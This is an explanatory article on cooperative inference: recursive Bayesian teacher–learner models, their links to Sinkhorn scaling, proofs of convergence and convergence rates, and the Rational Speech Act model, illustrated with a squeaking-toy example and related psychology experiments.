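# Cooperative inference and the fixed points of recursive teacher–learner reasoning

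## What is cooperative inference?

Cooperative inference is a mathematical model of teaching and communication. A teacher knows which of several hypotheses is true and chooses data (examples, demonstrations, words) to convey it. A learner sees the data and infers the hypothesis. The teacher chooses data by predicting what the learner will conclude from it, and the learner interprets the data by considering how the teacher chooses. Psychologists developed the model to explain how people learn so much from so few examples. Mathematicians and computer scientists have since studied it as a general theory of how well two cooperating parties can communicate.

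An experiment with a squeaking toy shows this kind of inference. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers in a science museum a toy made of coloured pipes with four hidden functions. Pulling one tube made a squeak, and the other functions were a light, a pad that played notes and a mirror. For one group, the experimenter said she would show how the toy worked, then pulled the squeaker tube twice. Of the other three functions, these children found 0.72 on average. A second group saw the same demonstration, but the experimenter broke off right afterwards because she had forgotten to write something down. They found 1.3. Children who saw her set off the squeak as if by accident found 1.2, and children who saw no demonstration found 1.15.

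The first group could infer that the toy had no light from the teacher's choice to show only the squeak, though the squeak itself is no evidence either way. She knew the toy and wanted to help, so she would have shown a light if there had been one. The interruption undermines this inference because it gives another reason for her to stop. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (2025) reports a later experiment with a four-function toy, in which a teacher's instruction reduced the number of functions that children discovered only when it came with a demonstration. That fits the explanation, since a learner can infer something from an omission only after the teacher has chosen something to show.

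### The two equations

The model builds on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Write h for a hypothesis and d for a piece of data. The learner begins with a prior probability P(h) for each hypothesis and, after seeing d, moves to

P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / Σ P(d|h′) P(h′),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses under consideration. The term P(d|h), the likelihood, is the probability of seeing d if h is true, and it depends on where the data come from.

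*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) contrasts three ways of choosing examples for a learner. Under weak sampling, someone picks any object in the room at random and truthfully says whether it is, for instance, a cat, so the learner gets information only from the label. Under strong sampling, someone picks at random from the cats. This favours narrow concepts, because each member of a small set is more likely to be picked. A teacher instead picks an example that will help the learner, which depends on how the learner will interpret it. To interpret the example, the learner needs to know how likely the teacher was to choose it under each possible concept, and that likelihood depends on the learner's own expected inferences.

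Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, write this circle as a pair of equations:

P_L(h|d) = P_T(d|h) P_L0(h) / P_L(d)

P_T(d|h) = P_L(h|d) P_T0(d) / P_T(h)

The top line is the learner's inference by Bayes' rule, with the teacher's actual policy, P_T(d|h), as the likelihood and P_L0(h) as the learner's prior. The bottom line is better read as the teacher's rule for choosing data. She picks each datum with probability proportional to the learner's belief in the true hypothesis after seeing it, multiplied by P_T0(d), her prior tendency to use that datum. This rule has the same form as Bayes' rule, but the teacher already knows h and has nothing to infer. The denominators only make the probabilities sum to one.

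A teacher who follows this rule sometimes gives a second-best example. Shafto and colleagues prefer this to always giving the best one, because a teacher who always gives the best example relies on a perfect model of the learner, and one who varies her choices does less badly when her model is wrong.

Each equation depends on the solution to the other, so solving them means finding a pair of strategies that fit each other. Such a pair is called a fixed point because another round of mutual reasoning leaves it unchanged. One way to look for a fixed point is to start with some initial teacher, work out the learner's best inferences about her, work out how a teacher would respond to that learner, and repeat. The starting point is the consistency matrix M, a table with one row for each datum and one column for each hypothesis. Its entries give how well each datum fits each hypothesis before the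 teacher and learner reason about each other. In simple cases, an entry is 1 if the datum is true of the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. M appears in neither equation, but it matters because, as Shafto and colleagues point out, the equations generally have several solutions and the starting distribution determines which one is selected.

M and the two priors are the model's common ground, the information that both parties take themselves to share. The term comes from the study of language and means more than having the same information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty tells Fred and Barney that she will be in town tomorrow. If she writes to each separately, both know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she writes one message to both, it becomes common ground. The teacher and learner need common ground because each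 has to predict the other's reasoning from M.

When both priors are uniform, the learner's equation reduces to dividing each row of the table by its sum, and the teacher's reduces to dividing each column by its sum.

### A worked example

Suppose a toy either only squeaks (hypothesis h1) or squeaks and lights up (h2). The teacher can demonstrate the squeak alone (d1) or the squeak and the light (d2). d1 is consistent with both hypotheses, but d2 is consistent only with h2.

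| | h1: squeaks only | h2: squeaks and lights up |
|---|---|---|
| d1: show the squeak | 1 | 1 |
| d2: show squeak and light | 0 | 1 |

Both hypotheses start out equally likely, and the teacher has no prior preference between the demonstrations. The recursion starts with a literal teacher, called level 0, who picks at random among the demonstrations that fit the true hypothesis. She always shows d1 if h1 is true, and shows d1 or d2 with equal probability if h2 is true.

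The level-0 learner does Bayesian inference about this literal teacher. After d2 he is certain of h2. The teacher always sends d1 under h1 and sends it half the time under h2, so after d1 the learner gives h2 a probability of ½ / (1 + ½) = 1/3 and already leans towards h1.

The level-1 teacher chooses data in proportion to how probable that learner would then find the true hypothesis. Suppose the truth is h2. The learner would give h2 a probability of 1 after seeing d2 and 1/3 after seeing d1, so she sends d1 with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4. The level-1 learner knows this, so on seeing d1 he gives h2 a probability of (1/4) / (1 + 1/4) = 1/5. At level 2, the teacher sends d1 with probability 1/6, and the learner who sees it gives h2 a probability of 1/7.

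Each step by the teacher or learner replaces a probability x with x / (1 + x), which adds one to 1/x. The denominators therefore increase by one at each step, from 2 for the first teacher to 3 for the first learner, then 4, and so on. At level k, the teacher conveys h2 with d1 with probability 1/(2k+2), and the learner infers h2 from d1 with probability 1/(2k+3). Both probabilities approach zero but stay positive at every finite level, and in the limit d1 means h1 and d2 means h2.

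The learner takes d1 to mean h1, even though it is equally true of both hypotheses. A teacher who wants to convey h2 can use d2, which leaves no doubt, but one who wants to convey h1 has only d1. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2019) describes the learner as reasoning that the teacher must have meant h1, since otherwise she would have picked d2. The two never had to agree on a code, because both could work this out from M. If the zero in the table were a 1, both demonstrations would fit both toys equally well, and no amount of mutual reasoning could tell the hypotheses apart.

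To measure how well a teacher and a learner do together, Yang and colleagues take the probability that the learner infers the hypothesis that the teacher meant, and average it over the hypotheses:

index = (1 / number of hypotheses) × Σ P_L(h|d) P_T(d|h),

with the sum over every pair of datum and hypothesis. They name this quantity the transmission index when it describes any teacher and any learner, and the cooperative index when both have reached the fixed point. The second name will serve for both, with the level stated wherever the parties stop short of the fixed point. It runs from 0 to 1. If the teacher uses a perfect one-to-one code and the learner reads it correctly, the index is 1. If he reads the same code back to front, it is 0, even though neither of them is ever in doubt. If there are two hypotheses and he ignores the data and splits his belief evenly, it is 1/2.

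In the toy example at level 0, a teacher with h1 in mind always sends d1, and the learner then gives h1 a probability of 2/3. A teacher with h2 in mind sends d1 half the time, and the learner then gives h2 a probability of 1/3. The other half of the time the teacher sends d2, and the learner is certain of h2. On average, the learner gives h2 a probability of ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 1 = 2/3. Both hypotheses give 2/3, so the index is 2/3. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

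| Level | Teacher sends d1 to convey h2 | Learner infers h2 from d1 | Cooperative index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/7 | 6/7 |
| k | 1/(2k+2) | 1/(2k+3) | (2k+2)/(2k+3) |

The first extra level raises the index by about 13 percentage points and the next by about 6. At the fixed point the index is 1.

The recursion can start from a literal teacher or a literal learner, and papers differ on which they use. Wang and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues before them, start the same example from a literal learner, who sees d1 and splits his belief evenly between the hypotheses. The learner's probabilities are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and the teacher's are 1/3, 1/5, 1/7, so the two columns of fractions are swapped. The index still goes 2/3, 4/5, 6/7, and the limit is the same. But "one round of reasoning" refers to a different teacher–learner pair in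 each scheme, which matters when comparing results about depth.

### Where the idea comes from

The older source of the idea is the philosophy of language. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires at that point. He grouped his maxims under this cooperative principle: give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, say only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. Listeners use these expectations to work out what a speaker leaves unsaid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* repeats his example of a driver who is low on fuel and hears that there is a station around the corner. The remark would be irrelevant if the station were shut, so the driver concludes that the speaker thinks it is open.

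Grice expected the same principle to hold outside conversation. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. The squeaking toy is another such case, where a demonstration replaces a remark.

He also hoped to show that anyone who cares about the aims of conversation has reason to follow the maxims, though he admitted he was not sure he could. The coupled equations supply part of that argument for a narrow class of cases. The level-1 teacher is informative without being given a maxim that requires it. She shows the light, when there is one, because she wants the learner to believe the truth and can predict what he will conclude from each demonstration.

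Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman turned this kind of reasoning into a model of teaching in a 2008 conference paper, and developed it with Thomas Griffiths in the 2014 article. In their main example, a teacher thinks of a rectangle and marks points on a board as inside or outside it. Two points marked as inside fit many rectangles, but a learner who expects help will take them for opposite corners and guess the smallest rectangle around them. A teacher who expects this will put the points in opposite corners. Rational Speech Act models, which apply similar recursive reasoning to how people choose and interpret words, grew out of the same line of work.

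Computer scientists had separately studied good teaching by counting examples. The teaching dimension of a concept is the smallest number of examples that rules out every other concept. For the rectangle, Shafto and colleagues put the number at six: two points inside to mark its extent and four outside to mark its boundaries. The cooperative learner can make a strong guess from two points because he also considers that somebody chose them over others, which is information the teaching dimension leaves out.

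Yang and colleagues made the connection exact. In the toy example, h2 has a teaching set because d2 rules out h1. But h1 has none, because the only demonstration that fits it, d1, also fits h2. Its teaching dimension is infinite by convention, so the average over the two hypotheses is infinite too. The average becomes finite at the fixed point, where each demonstration goes with only one hypothesis. At every level before that it stays infinite, because there is still some probability that d1 means h2. Unlike the average teaching dimension, which shows only whether a code is perfect, the cooperative index also measures how close an imperfect code is to perfect.

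### Three uses of the model

Researchers use these equations to describe people, to judge how good communication could be, and to design machines. Evidence that the equations work for one of these purposes often doesn't show that they work for another.

As a psychological theory, the model has to match what people do. In the rectangle game, Shafto and colleagues asked 18 students to teach rectangles using two points for each. Adjusting for area, 87 per cent of the points they placed inside were in the corners, and 97 per cent of those outside were close to the boundary. Students who only had to guess the rectangle tended to draw it with the two inside points in its corners if they believed a teacher had picked the points, but not if they had picked the points themselves. In another experiment, 28 students each chose three cards to teach the typical length of a line and how much it varied.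 About half chose one short, one medium and one long line, as the model predicts. Random sampling would mostly have produced three medium lines.

These results are good evidence that people choose helpful examples and expect others to do so, but much weaker evidence that people reason recursively. Shafto and colleagues present the model as an account of where the reasoning ends up, and leave open whether anybody carries out the steps. They also found that students who had taught first made inferences closer to the model's when they later became learners. They suggest that these students remembered which examples they had used and skipped the computation. The toy experiment also doesn't settle how many rounds of reasoning children do. Bonawitz and colleagues observe that further rounds strengthen the inference that the toy has no other functions but do not change its direction, so a child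 who stops exploring might be reasoning at level 1 or at level 10.

The model can serve as a standard without any claim about psychology. It gives the success rate that two ideal reasoners could reach from a given M, so a designer can use it to compare one M with another. Yang and colleagues did this for a small curve-fitting problem, where the data must convey whether the underlying curve is a straight line or a parabola, by varying the assumed distribution of measurement errors. Only a distribution with a hard limit, under which errors beyond a certain size are impossible, allowed an index of 1 at every signal strength, because a hard limit puts zeros into M, as in the toy example. They suggest that a model built this way would be easier to explain to people, because a few examples could identify which version of it is in use.

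For machines, the method most closely related to cooperative inference is machine teaching, in which a teacher picks training examples for a learning algorithm. Yang and colleagues treat it as a single step of the recursion, with a teacher who always picks the best example and a learner who does not reason about the teacher. In their example, an algorithm has to find a cut-off of 1, 2 or 3 from two numbers, one labelled as below the cut-off and the other as at or above it. If the teacher can use any pair of numbers from 0 to 3, she can single out each cut-off and the index is 1. If the lower number must be 0, the pair 0 and 1 still identifies the cut-off 1, but 0 and 2 fits two cut-offs and 0 and 3 fits all three, so the index drops to 0.611.

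Full cooperative inference brings it back to 1 with the same three examples. A learner who reasons about the teacher can infer the cut-off 3 from 0 and 3, since a teacher with 1 or 2 in mind had something better to send. That gain depends on building the learner to expect a teacher who reasons in the matching way. A programmer who writes both the teacher and the learner can guarantee this match. In assistance games, where a robot must learn a person's objective while helping with it, the teacher is human, so the designer has to find out how that person chooses.

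## Does the recursion converge, and how fast?

Mutual reasoning always converges when M is finite, as long as every datum fits at least one hypothesis and every hypothesis fits at least one datum. The speed varies widely. With the two toys of the worked example, the teacher and learner need 49 levels of reasoning to raise the index to 0.99, and 499 to raise it to 0.999. Other tables reach their fixed point in one step.

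### Reasoning as rescaling

In one level of reasoning with uniform priors, the teacher normalises each column by dividing it by its sum, and the learner then normalises each row in the same way.

Yang and colleagues recognised this as Sinkhorn scaling, which Knight's *The Sinkhorn-Knopp Algorithm* (2006) traces to the 1930s, when people used it to calculate traffic flows and predict telephone traffic. Uniform priors simplify the arithmetic, but *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) proves that the recursion is still Sinkhorn scaling with other priors, except that each step rescales the rows or columns to match the prior probabilities.

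### Square tables

Suppose M has as many data as hypotheses. Sinkhorn and Knopp (1967) proved in *Concerning nonnegative matrices and doubly stochastic matrices* that the procedure converges to a doubly stochastic table, in which every row and column sums to 1, if and only if M has at least one positive diagonal. When it does, the teacher and learner end up with the same table, since neither normalisation changes it. The toy example has one positive diagonal, which pairs d1 with h1 and d2 with h2. The opposite pairing fails because d2 doesn't fit h1.

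Yang and colleagues prove that a positive diagonal is enough for the recursion to converge by tracking the product of the diagonal's entries. After the learner's step every row sums to 1, so the n column sums average 1. The teacher then divides each column by its sum, which divides the diagonal's product by the product of the column sums. Positive numbers that average 1 have a product of at most 1, with equality only if they all equal 1. So the teacher's step raises the diagonal's product unless the columns already sum to 1, and the learner's step does the same for the rows. The diagonal's product can't exceed 1, because the entries are probabilities, so it must level off, which it can do only as all the row and column sums approach 1. In the toy example the product goes 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, approaching 1.

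A positive diagonal is necessary because every doubly stochastic table has one. This follows from a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann that every such table is a weighted average of one-to-one codes. Rescaling never turns a zero into a positive number, so M must have had the positive diagonal from the start.

### Tables of any shape

Most teaching problems don't have equal numbers of data and hypotheses. Suppose there is a third toy, which squeaks and has a mirror that the teacher has no way of showing. There are now three hypotheses and still only two demonstrations. The squeak fits all three toys, and the squeak with the light fits only the toy that lights up. The recursion leads to these strategies:

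| | Squeaks only | Squeaks, hidden mirror | Squeaks and lights up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the squeak | teacher 1, learner 1/2 | teacher 1, learner 1/2 | 0 for both |
| Show squeak and light | 0 for both | 0 for both | 1 for both |

The teacher's columns and the learner's rows must each sum to 1, but a single table cannot always satisfy both conditions. Wang and colleagues call two tables a stable pair if normalising the columns of the learner's table gives the teacher's and normalising the rows of the teacher's gives the learner's. They prove that the recursion converges to a stable pair from every rectangular M without empty rows or columns, including square tables with no positive diagonal. Sinkhorn and Knopp's positive-diagonal condition therefore determines only whether the teacher and learner end with the same table, not whether a fixed point exists.

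The proof first shows that a stable pair always exists. From any M, one can keep just enough positive entries to leave groups that each match one datum with one or more hypotheses, or one hypothesis with one or more data. Normalising the rows of the remaining matrix gives one half of a stable pair, and normalising its columns gives the other.

It remains to show that the recursion converges to a single pair. All its tables have entries between 0 and 1, so some subsequence converges, though different subsequences might have different limits. Entries that are zero in M stay zero, and an entry that is positive in some stable pair can't shrink to zero, by an argument much like the one about diagonal products. So all the possible limits have zeros in the same places, which also fixes their row and column sums. Each limit can also be obtained from the same table by multiplying its rows and columns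 by constants. Two tables related in this way with equal row and column sums are identical, so each M has only one limit, though different Ms can lead to different fixed points.

In a stable pair of learner and teacher tables, the pattern of zeros determines the column sums. Moving from the learner's table to the teacher's divides each positive entry by its column sum, c. Moving back divides it by its row sum in the teacher's table, r. The entry must return to its old value, so r × c = 1. Every hypothesis with a positive entry for a given datum therefore has the same c, as does any hypothesis connected to it through a chain of shared data. The table divides into blocks with only zeros between them. In a block with u data and v hypotheses, each of the learner's u rows sums to 1, so the entries total u. The v columns have equal sums, so c = u/v.

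In the example, one block contains the squeak and the two toys it could indicate, with c = 1/2. The other contains the light and the toy that lights up, with c = 1. The learner can confuse only the two toys in the first block. The index is 2/3, the highest value any strategies could achieve with two demonstrations and three equally weighted hypotheses.

### How fast it converges

Convergence is geometric if each round eventually cuts the remaining error by at least a fixed proportion. For a square M with a positive diagonal, Soules proved in *The rate of convergence of Sinkhorn balancing* (1991) that convergence is geometric if every positive entry lies on some positive diagonal. *Implications of convergence rates in Sinkhorn balancing* (1993) proved the converse, so for such an M, even one positive entry that lies on no positive diagonal makes convergence slower than geometric.

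Knight worked out the rate for the geometric case. In the long run, each round multiplies the error by the square of the limit table's second singular value, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the table keeps the hypotheses further apart. Take two data and two hypotheses, and suppose that at the fixed point each datum conveys its main meaning with probability p. The second singular value is then 2p − 1 (for p above 1/2), which gives these figures:

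| p | Cooperative index | Share of the error left after each round | Rounds to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 57 |

The closer the final code is to perfect, the longer the parties take to reach it. The original two-toy example would come after the last row, because its final code is perfect. The entry that has to shrink to zero, the squeak as a signal for the toy that lights up, is not on any positive diagonal.

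Each step there replaces that entry, x, with x / (1 + x), which removes only about x². The next step removes about 0.009 when x is 0.1 and about 0.0001 when x is 0.01. The reciprocal 1/x grows by 2 with every full level, so after k levels the error is roughly 1/(2k) wherever it started. A teacher who began with a 1 per cent chance of using the ambiguous signal would need 50 levels to halve that chance.

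Knight points out that in a case like this the table converges but the numbers that multiply its rows and columns do not, because no finite multipliers can turn a 1 into a 0. Qu, Galichon and colleagues (2023), in *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling*, show that in general convergence is geometric from the first round when finite multipliers can bring the rows and columns to their target sums. Convergence is slower when the procedure reaches those sums in the limit without such multipliers.

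### A shortcut to the fixed point

Anyone who only wants the fixed point can avoid the slow cases. Wang and colleagues prove that deleting the entries on no positive diagonal leaves the limit of a square M unchanged. Their example has three data and three hypotheses, with two entries that nobody has been able to measure:

| | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 1 | ? | 1 |
| d2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d3 | 1 | ? | 1 |

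In any one-to-one code, d2 must convey h2 because it fits no other hypothesis. Neither unknown entry can then belong to a positive diagonal, so both can be set to zero. Normalising the remaining matrix once gives the fixed point, where d2 means h2 with certainty and d1 and d3 each mean h1 or h3 with equal probability. The index is (4 × 0.5² + 1²) / 3 = 2/3. If either unknown entry is positive, the full recursion converges to the same fixed point but takes infinitely many steps.

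The shortcut does not show how well people would do if they stopped early, because the entries it deletes make a large difference to a teacher and learner who think only one level ahead, even though they don't affect ideal reasoners. If both unknown entries are 1, the index is 5/12 at level 0 and 11/21 at level 1, well short of 2/3. If both are 0, the index is 2/3 from the beginning.

In *Convergence of the Sinkhorn algorithm when the Schrödinger problem has no solution*, Baradat and Ventre (2022) obtain a similar shortcut for tables of any shape and any target sums, which covers non-uniform priors. They show that when no table can meet both sets of sums, the procedure ends up alternating between two limits, like the teacher's and learner's tables in the hidden-mirror example. The limits stay the same if we first remove the entries that vanish in them.

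They also state that convergence is geometric only if no entry vanishes, but it can be geometric even when one does. In the hidden-mirror example, the teacher's probability of showing only the squeak to convey the toy that lights up goes 1/2, 1/6, 1/14, 1/30, falling by more than half each time. This entry vanishes quickly because it connects blocks with different ratios of data to hypotheses. Entries between blocks with the same ratio vanish slowly, as in the two-toy example, where each block has one datum and one hypothesis.

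### When communication becomes perfect

For a square M with at least one positive diagonal, Yang and colleagues prove that the index at the fixed point is 1 exactly when M has only one positive diagonal. At the fixed point, the teacher and learner share one doubly stochastic table, so the index is the sum of its squared entries divided by n. No entry exceeds 1, so each square is at most as large as the entry itself, and the entries sum to n. The index can therefore reach 1 only if every entry is 0 or 1, which makes the table a one-to-one code. The entries on a positive diagonal stay above 0 in the limit, because their product never decreases during the recursion. If M has two positive diagonals, the entries on both stay above 0, so the code remains ambiguous and the index is below 1.

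A matrix has exactly one positive diagonal exactly when its rows and columns can be reordered to make it triangular, with positive entries along the main diagonal and only zeros below it. In other words, the hypotheses can be ordered so that each has its own datum that fits it and rules out all the hypotheses before it.

In a larger example, every toy squeaks and may also have any combination of a light, a pad that plays notes and a mirror, which makes eight toys. The teacher always shows the squeak and can add any selection of the toy's other functions. If we list the toys from fewest functions to most, a demonstration of everything a toy does rules out every toy earlier in the list, because each of those lacks at least one function shown. The table is triangular, so the fixed point is a perfect code in which the teacher shows every function the toy has and the learner infers that it has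 no others.

The recursion can take many levels to get close to the fixed point. This table behaves like three separate copies of the two-toy example, one for each optional function, so the index at each level is the cube of the two-toy index at that level. It is 0.30 at level 0, 0.51 at level 1 and 0.88 at level 10. With 20 optional functions, the fixed point is still perfect, but the index is only 0.01 at level 1 and 0.41 at level 10.

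Slow convergence is typical. If a triangular M has any positive entries outside its one positive diagonal, the recursion can't converge geometrically. If the recursion takes a square M to a perfect code, either M is already a one-to-one code or the convergence is slow.

An M with no zeros can't lead to a perfect code, because every possible pairing is a positive diagonal. This is why the curve-fitting problem needed bounded measurement errors.

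### How bad the fixed point can be

Wang and colleagues also give lower limits on the index that don't require running the recursion. Suppose again that M is square, with at least one positive diagonal. The limit table has n² entries that sum to n, so they average 1/n. The average of the squares is at least the square of the average, 1/n², so the squares sum to at least 1. Dividing by n gives

index ≥ 1/n.

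The two sides are equal when all the entries of M are the same. The data then carry no information, so the learner does no better than a random guess.

A better bound for some tables uses d, the number of positive diagonals. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, the limit is a weighted average of at most d one-to-one codes, with weights θ1, θ2 and so on that sum to 1. Squaring this average produces a term for each code with itself and a term for each pair of different codes. A code's term with itself contributes θ² to the index, and the terms for pairs are never negative. The index is therefore at least the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when all d weights equal 1/d. This gives

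index ≥ 1/d.

The table with the unknown entries has n = 3 and d = 2, since d2 must be matched with h2, while d1 and d3 can be matched with h1 and h3 in two ways. The bounds are 1/3 and 1/2, and the true index is 2/3. Each of the two codes has weight 1/2, so the squared weights sum to 1/2. The remaining 1/6 comes from the pair term, because both codes match d2 with h2.

The second bound helps only when d is smaller than n, but a table without zeros has d = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 positive diagonals. Counting them is also hard. For a table of zeros and ones, d equals the table's permanent. *Phase transition of the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm* (He, 2025) notes that computing the permanent is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems, even when at least half of every row and column consists of ones.

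Wang and colleagues offer a substitute for counting positive diagonals that needs only the number of positive entries, η, and the number of blocks that no reordering can break up further, τ. For an n-by-n table, the index is at least 1/(η − 2n + τ + 1). For a five-by-five table with 13 positive entries, two blocks and 12 positive diagonals, this lower bound is 1/6, compared with 1/12 from counting diagonals.

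### Infinite and very large tables

These theorems concern finite tables. The rectangle game has a continuum of possible rectangles and of points to mark, so the convergence proof doesn't apply unless somebody first divides the board into a grid. Yang and colleagues extend the index to countably infinite lists of data and hypotheses, but they assume that the recursion converges. Baradat and Ventre expect some of their results to carry over to continuous spaces but leave that case for later work.

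For a finite table with n rows and n columns, each round takes about n² operations because it has to go through every entry. With 20 optional functions, there are about a million toys and as many demonstrations, so the table has about a trillion entries. This table can be split into 20 small ones, but a table without such structure has to be processed whole.

The number of rounds depends on how dense the table is. In He's analysis, an n × n table is dense if more than half the entries in every row and column are at least some fixed fraction of the largest entry. On dense tables, the number of rounds needed to bring the total error in the row and column sums below ε grows only in proportion to log n − log ε. *Dimension-Free Sinkhorn for Optimal Transport* (2026) shows that some dense tables do need that many rounds when the target sums may vary, so He's rate can't be improved in general for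 that case. For any density below one half, some tables need a number of rounds proportional to n/ε.

Dense tables are bad for communication, however, since each datum fits a large share of the hypotheses. He proves that the row multipliers of a dense table stay within a constant ratio of one another, as do the column multipliers, so neither the index nor any entry in the limit can exceed a constant divided by n. A large dense M therefore converges quickly to a fixed point at which the learner seldom identifies the hypothesis the teacher meant.

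## Is there one fixed point or many?

Each M leads to a single fixed point, but the two equations have infinitely many solutions. With uniform priors and equal numbers of data and hypotheses, every doubly stochastic table is a fixed point, since neither normalisation changes it. With two data and two hypotheses, these are the tables

| | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | p | 1 − p |
| d2 | 1 − p | p |

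for any p from 0 to 1. The index is p² + (1 − p)². It equals 1 when p = 1 and d1 means h1, and also when p = 0 and the meanings are swapped. When p = 1/2 the data convey nothing and the index is 1/2. So the equations alone leave open whether the two parties understand each other perfectly or not at all, and the starting table decides.

Game theorists face a similar problem in signalling games, where a speaker sends a signal and both players gain if the listener recovers its meaning. *Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of two colours that a speaker could call "blue" and "purple". Calling the first "purple" and the second "green" would work just as well if both players expected it, though it would violate ordinary English. Each code is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The cooperative-inference equations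 also have solutions that are not Nash equilibria. A table with p = 0.6 solves them, but a teacher who cared only about success would always send the better datum instead of mixing.

### What rescaling preserves

Every positive diagonal has exactly one entry in each row and each column, so multiplying a row or column by a constant multiplies every diagonal's product by that constant. Sinkhorn scaling therefore never changes a cross ratio, which is one diagonal's product divided by another's.

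Wang and colleagues prove that a square M with at least one positive diagonal leads to a given doubly stochastic table exactly when M and that table have the same positive diagonals and cross ratios. They compare two tables, one with rows (3, 2, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) and the other with rows (9, 20, 6), (0, 5, 3) and (2, 0, 4). The same three diagonals are positive in both. Their products are 3, 2 and 1 in the first table and 180, 120 and 60 in the second, so the cross ratios agree. Both tables therefore lead to the same fixed point, with an index of about 0.47.

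With two data and two hypotheses there is only one cross ratio to consider,

R = (m11 × m22) / (m12 × m21),

and Yuan, Monroe and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Rational Speech Act model*, use it to find the fixed point without any recursion. The limit has p on one diagonal and 1 − p on the other, so its cross ratio is p² / (1 − p)². Setting this equal to R and taking square roots gives p / (1 − p) = √R, and so

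p = √R / (1 + √R).

In the two-toy example, m21 is 0, which makes R infinite and p equal to 1. If all four entries are equal, R is 1 and p is 1/2.

The formula can reverse what a datum literally suggests:

| | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| d2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Here d2 fits h1 twice as well as it fits h2, so a literal learner who sees d2 leans towards h1. But R is 0.09 / 0.04 = 2.25, which gives p = 0.6. At the fixed point d2 favours h2, because d1 is a much better choice for teaching h1.

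### The Rational Speech Act recursion

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, adds an adjustable parameter to this recursion. RSA papers call the teacher a speaker, the learner a listener, the data utterances and M a lexicon. In the notation used so far, the equations are

P_T(d|h) ∝ exp(α [log P_L(h|d) − C(d)])

P_L(h|d) ∝ P_T(d|h) P(h),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and C(d) is the cost of using d, such as the effort of saying a long word. The expression in square brackets is the teacher's utility. Taking the exponential of α times a logarithm raises the original number to the power α, so in every round the teacher raises the learner's probabilities to that power. (The exponent λ in the optimal-transport model acts only once, on the starting table.)

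At α = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as α grows she gets closer to always choosing the best datum. At α = 1, with a cost of −log P_T0(d), her rule is the same as in cooperative inference. If the priors are also uniform and the costs are equal, the recursion is ordinary Sinkhorn scaling, as Yuan and colleagues point out. Modellers tend to use values of α from 1 to about 50, according to *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021), though they seldom have a theoretical reason for a particular value.

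The symmetric table with p and 1 − p shows what α does. Suppose there are no costs and the priors are uniform. To convey h1, the teacher gives d1 a weight of p^α and d2 a weight of (1 − p)^α. The odds in favour of d1 were p / (1 − p), and they are now that number to the power α. The logarithm of the odds has therefore been through a single multiplication by α. The new table is still symmetric, so its rows already sum to 1 and the learner's step changes nothing. After k rounds,

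log-odds = α^k × initial log-odds.

| α | p at the start | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.9995 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.0005 | 0 |

When α is below 1, the log-odds shrink to zero and the data become uninformative. At α = 1, every value of p is a fixed point. Above 1, the parties move to one of two opposite codes, depending on the sign of the initial log-odds, unless p starts at exactly 1/2, where it stays. With α = 1.2, a start of p = 0.501 reaches only 0.54 after 20 rounds but 0.997 after 40, while a start of 0.499 moves equally far toward 0.

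This result extends to other tables through their cross ratios. Raising every entry to the power α raises every cross ratio to the power α. Normalising, costs and priors only multiply whole rows or columns, so they leave the cross ratios unchanged. After k rounds, each cross ratio is its value in M raised to the power α^k. If α is below 1 and M has no zeros, all the cross ratios approach 1, as in a table whose data carry no information. If α is above 1, the diagonal with the largest product in M comes to outweigh all the others, so if the parties end on a one-to-one code, it must be the one on that diagonal.

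Values of α above 1 also make the two-toy example converge quickly. With α = 1.2, the teacher and learner need 6 levels instead of 49 to reach an index of 0.99, and 8 instead of 499 to reach 0.999. Each round raises the small remaining error roughly to the power 1.2, so the error shrinks by a larger factor each time.

Adding rounds can therefore have the same effect as raising α. In the symmetric table, four rounds at α = 1.2 multiply the log-odds by 2.07, as does one round at α = 2.07. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* warns that, for this reason, the two often can't be told apart in data. But if α is below 1, no number of rounds can match the effect of an α above 1.

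### What the recursion maximises

Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, explain why α = 1 is the dividing line. They show that both parties' steps increase, or at least never reduce, the quantity

G = H + α × E[V].

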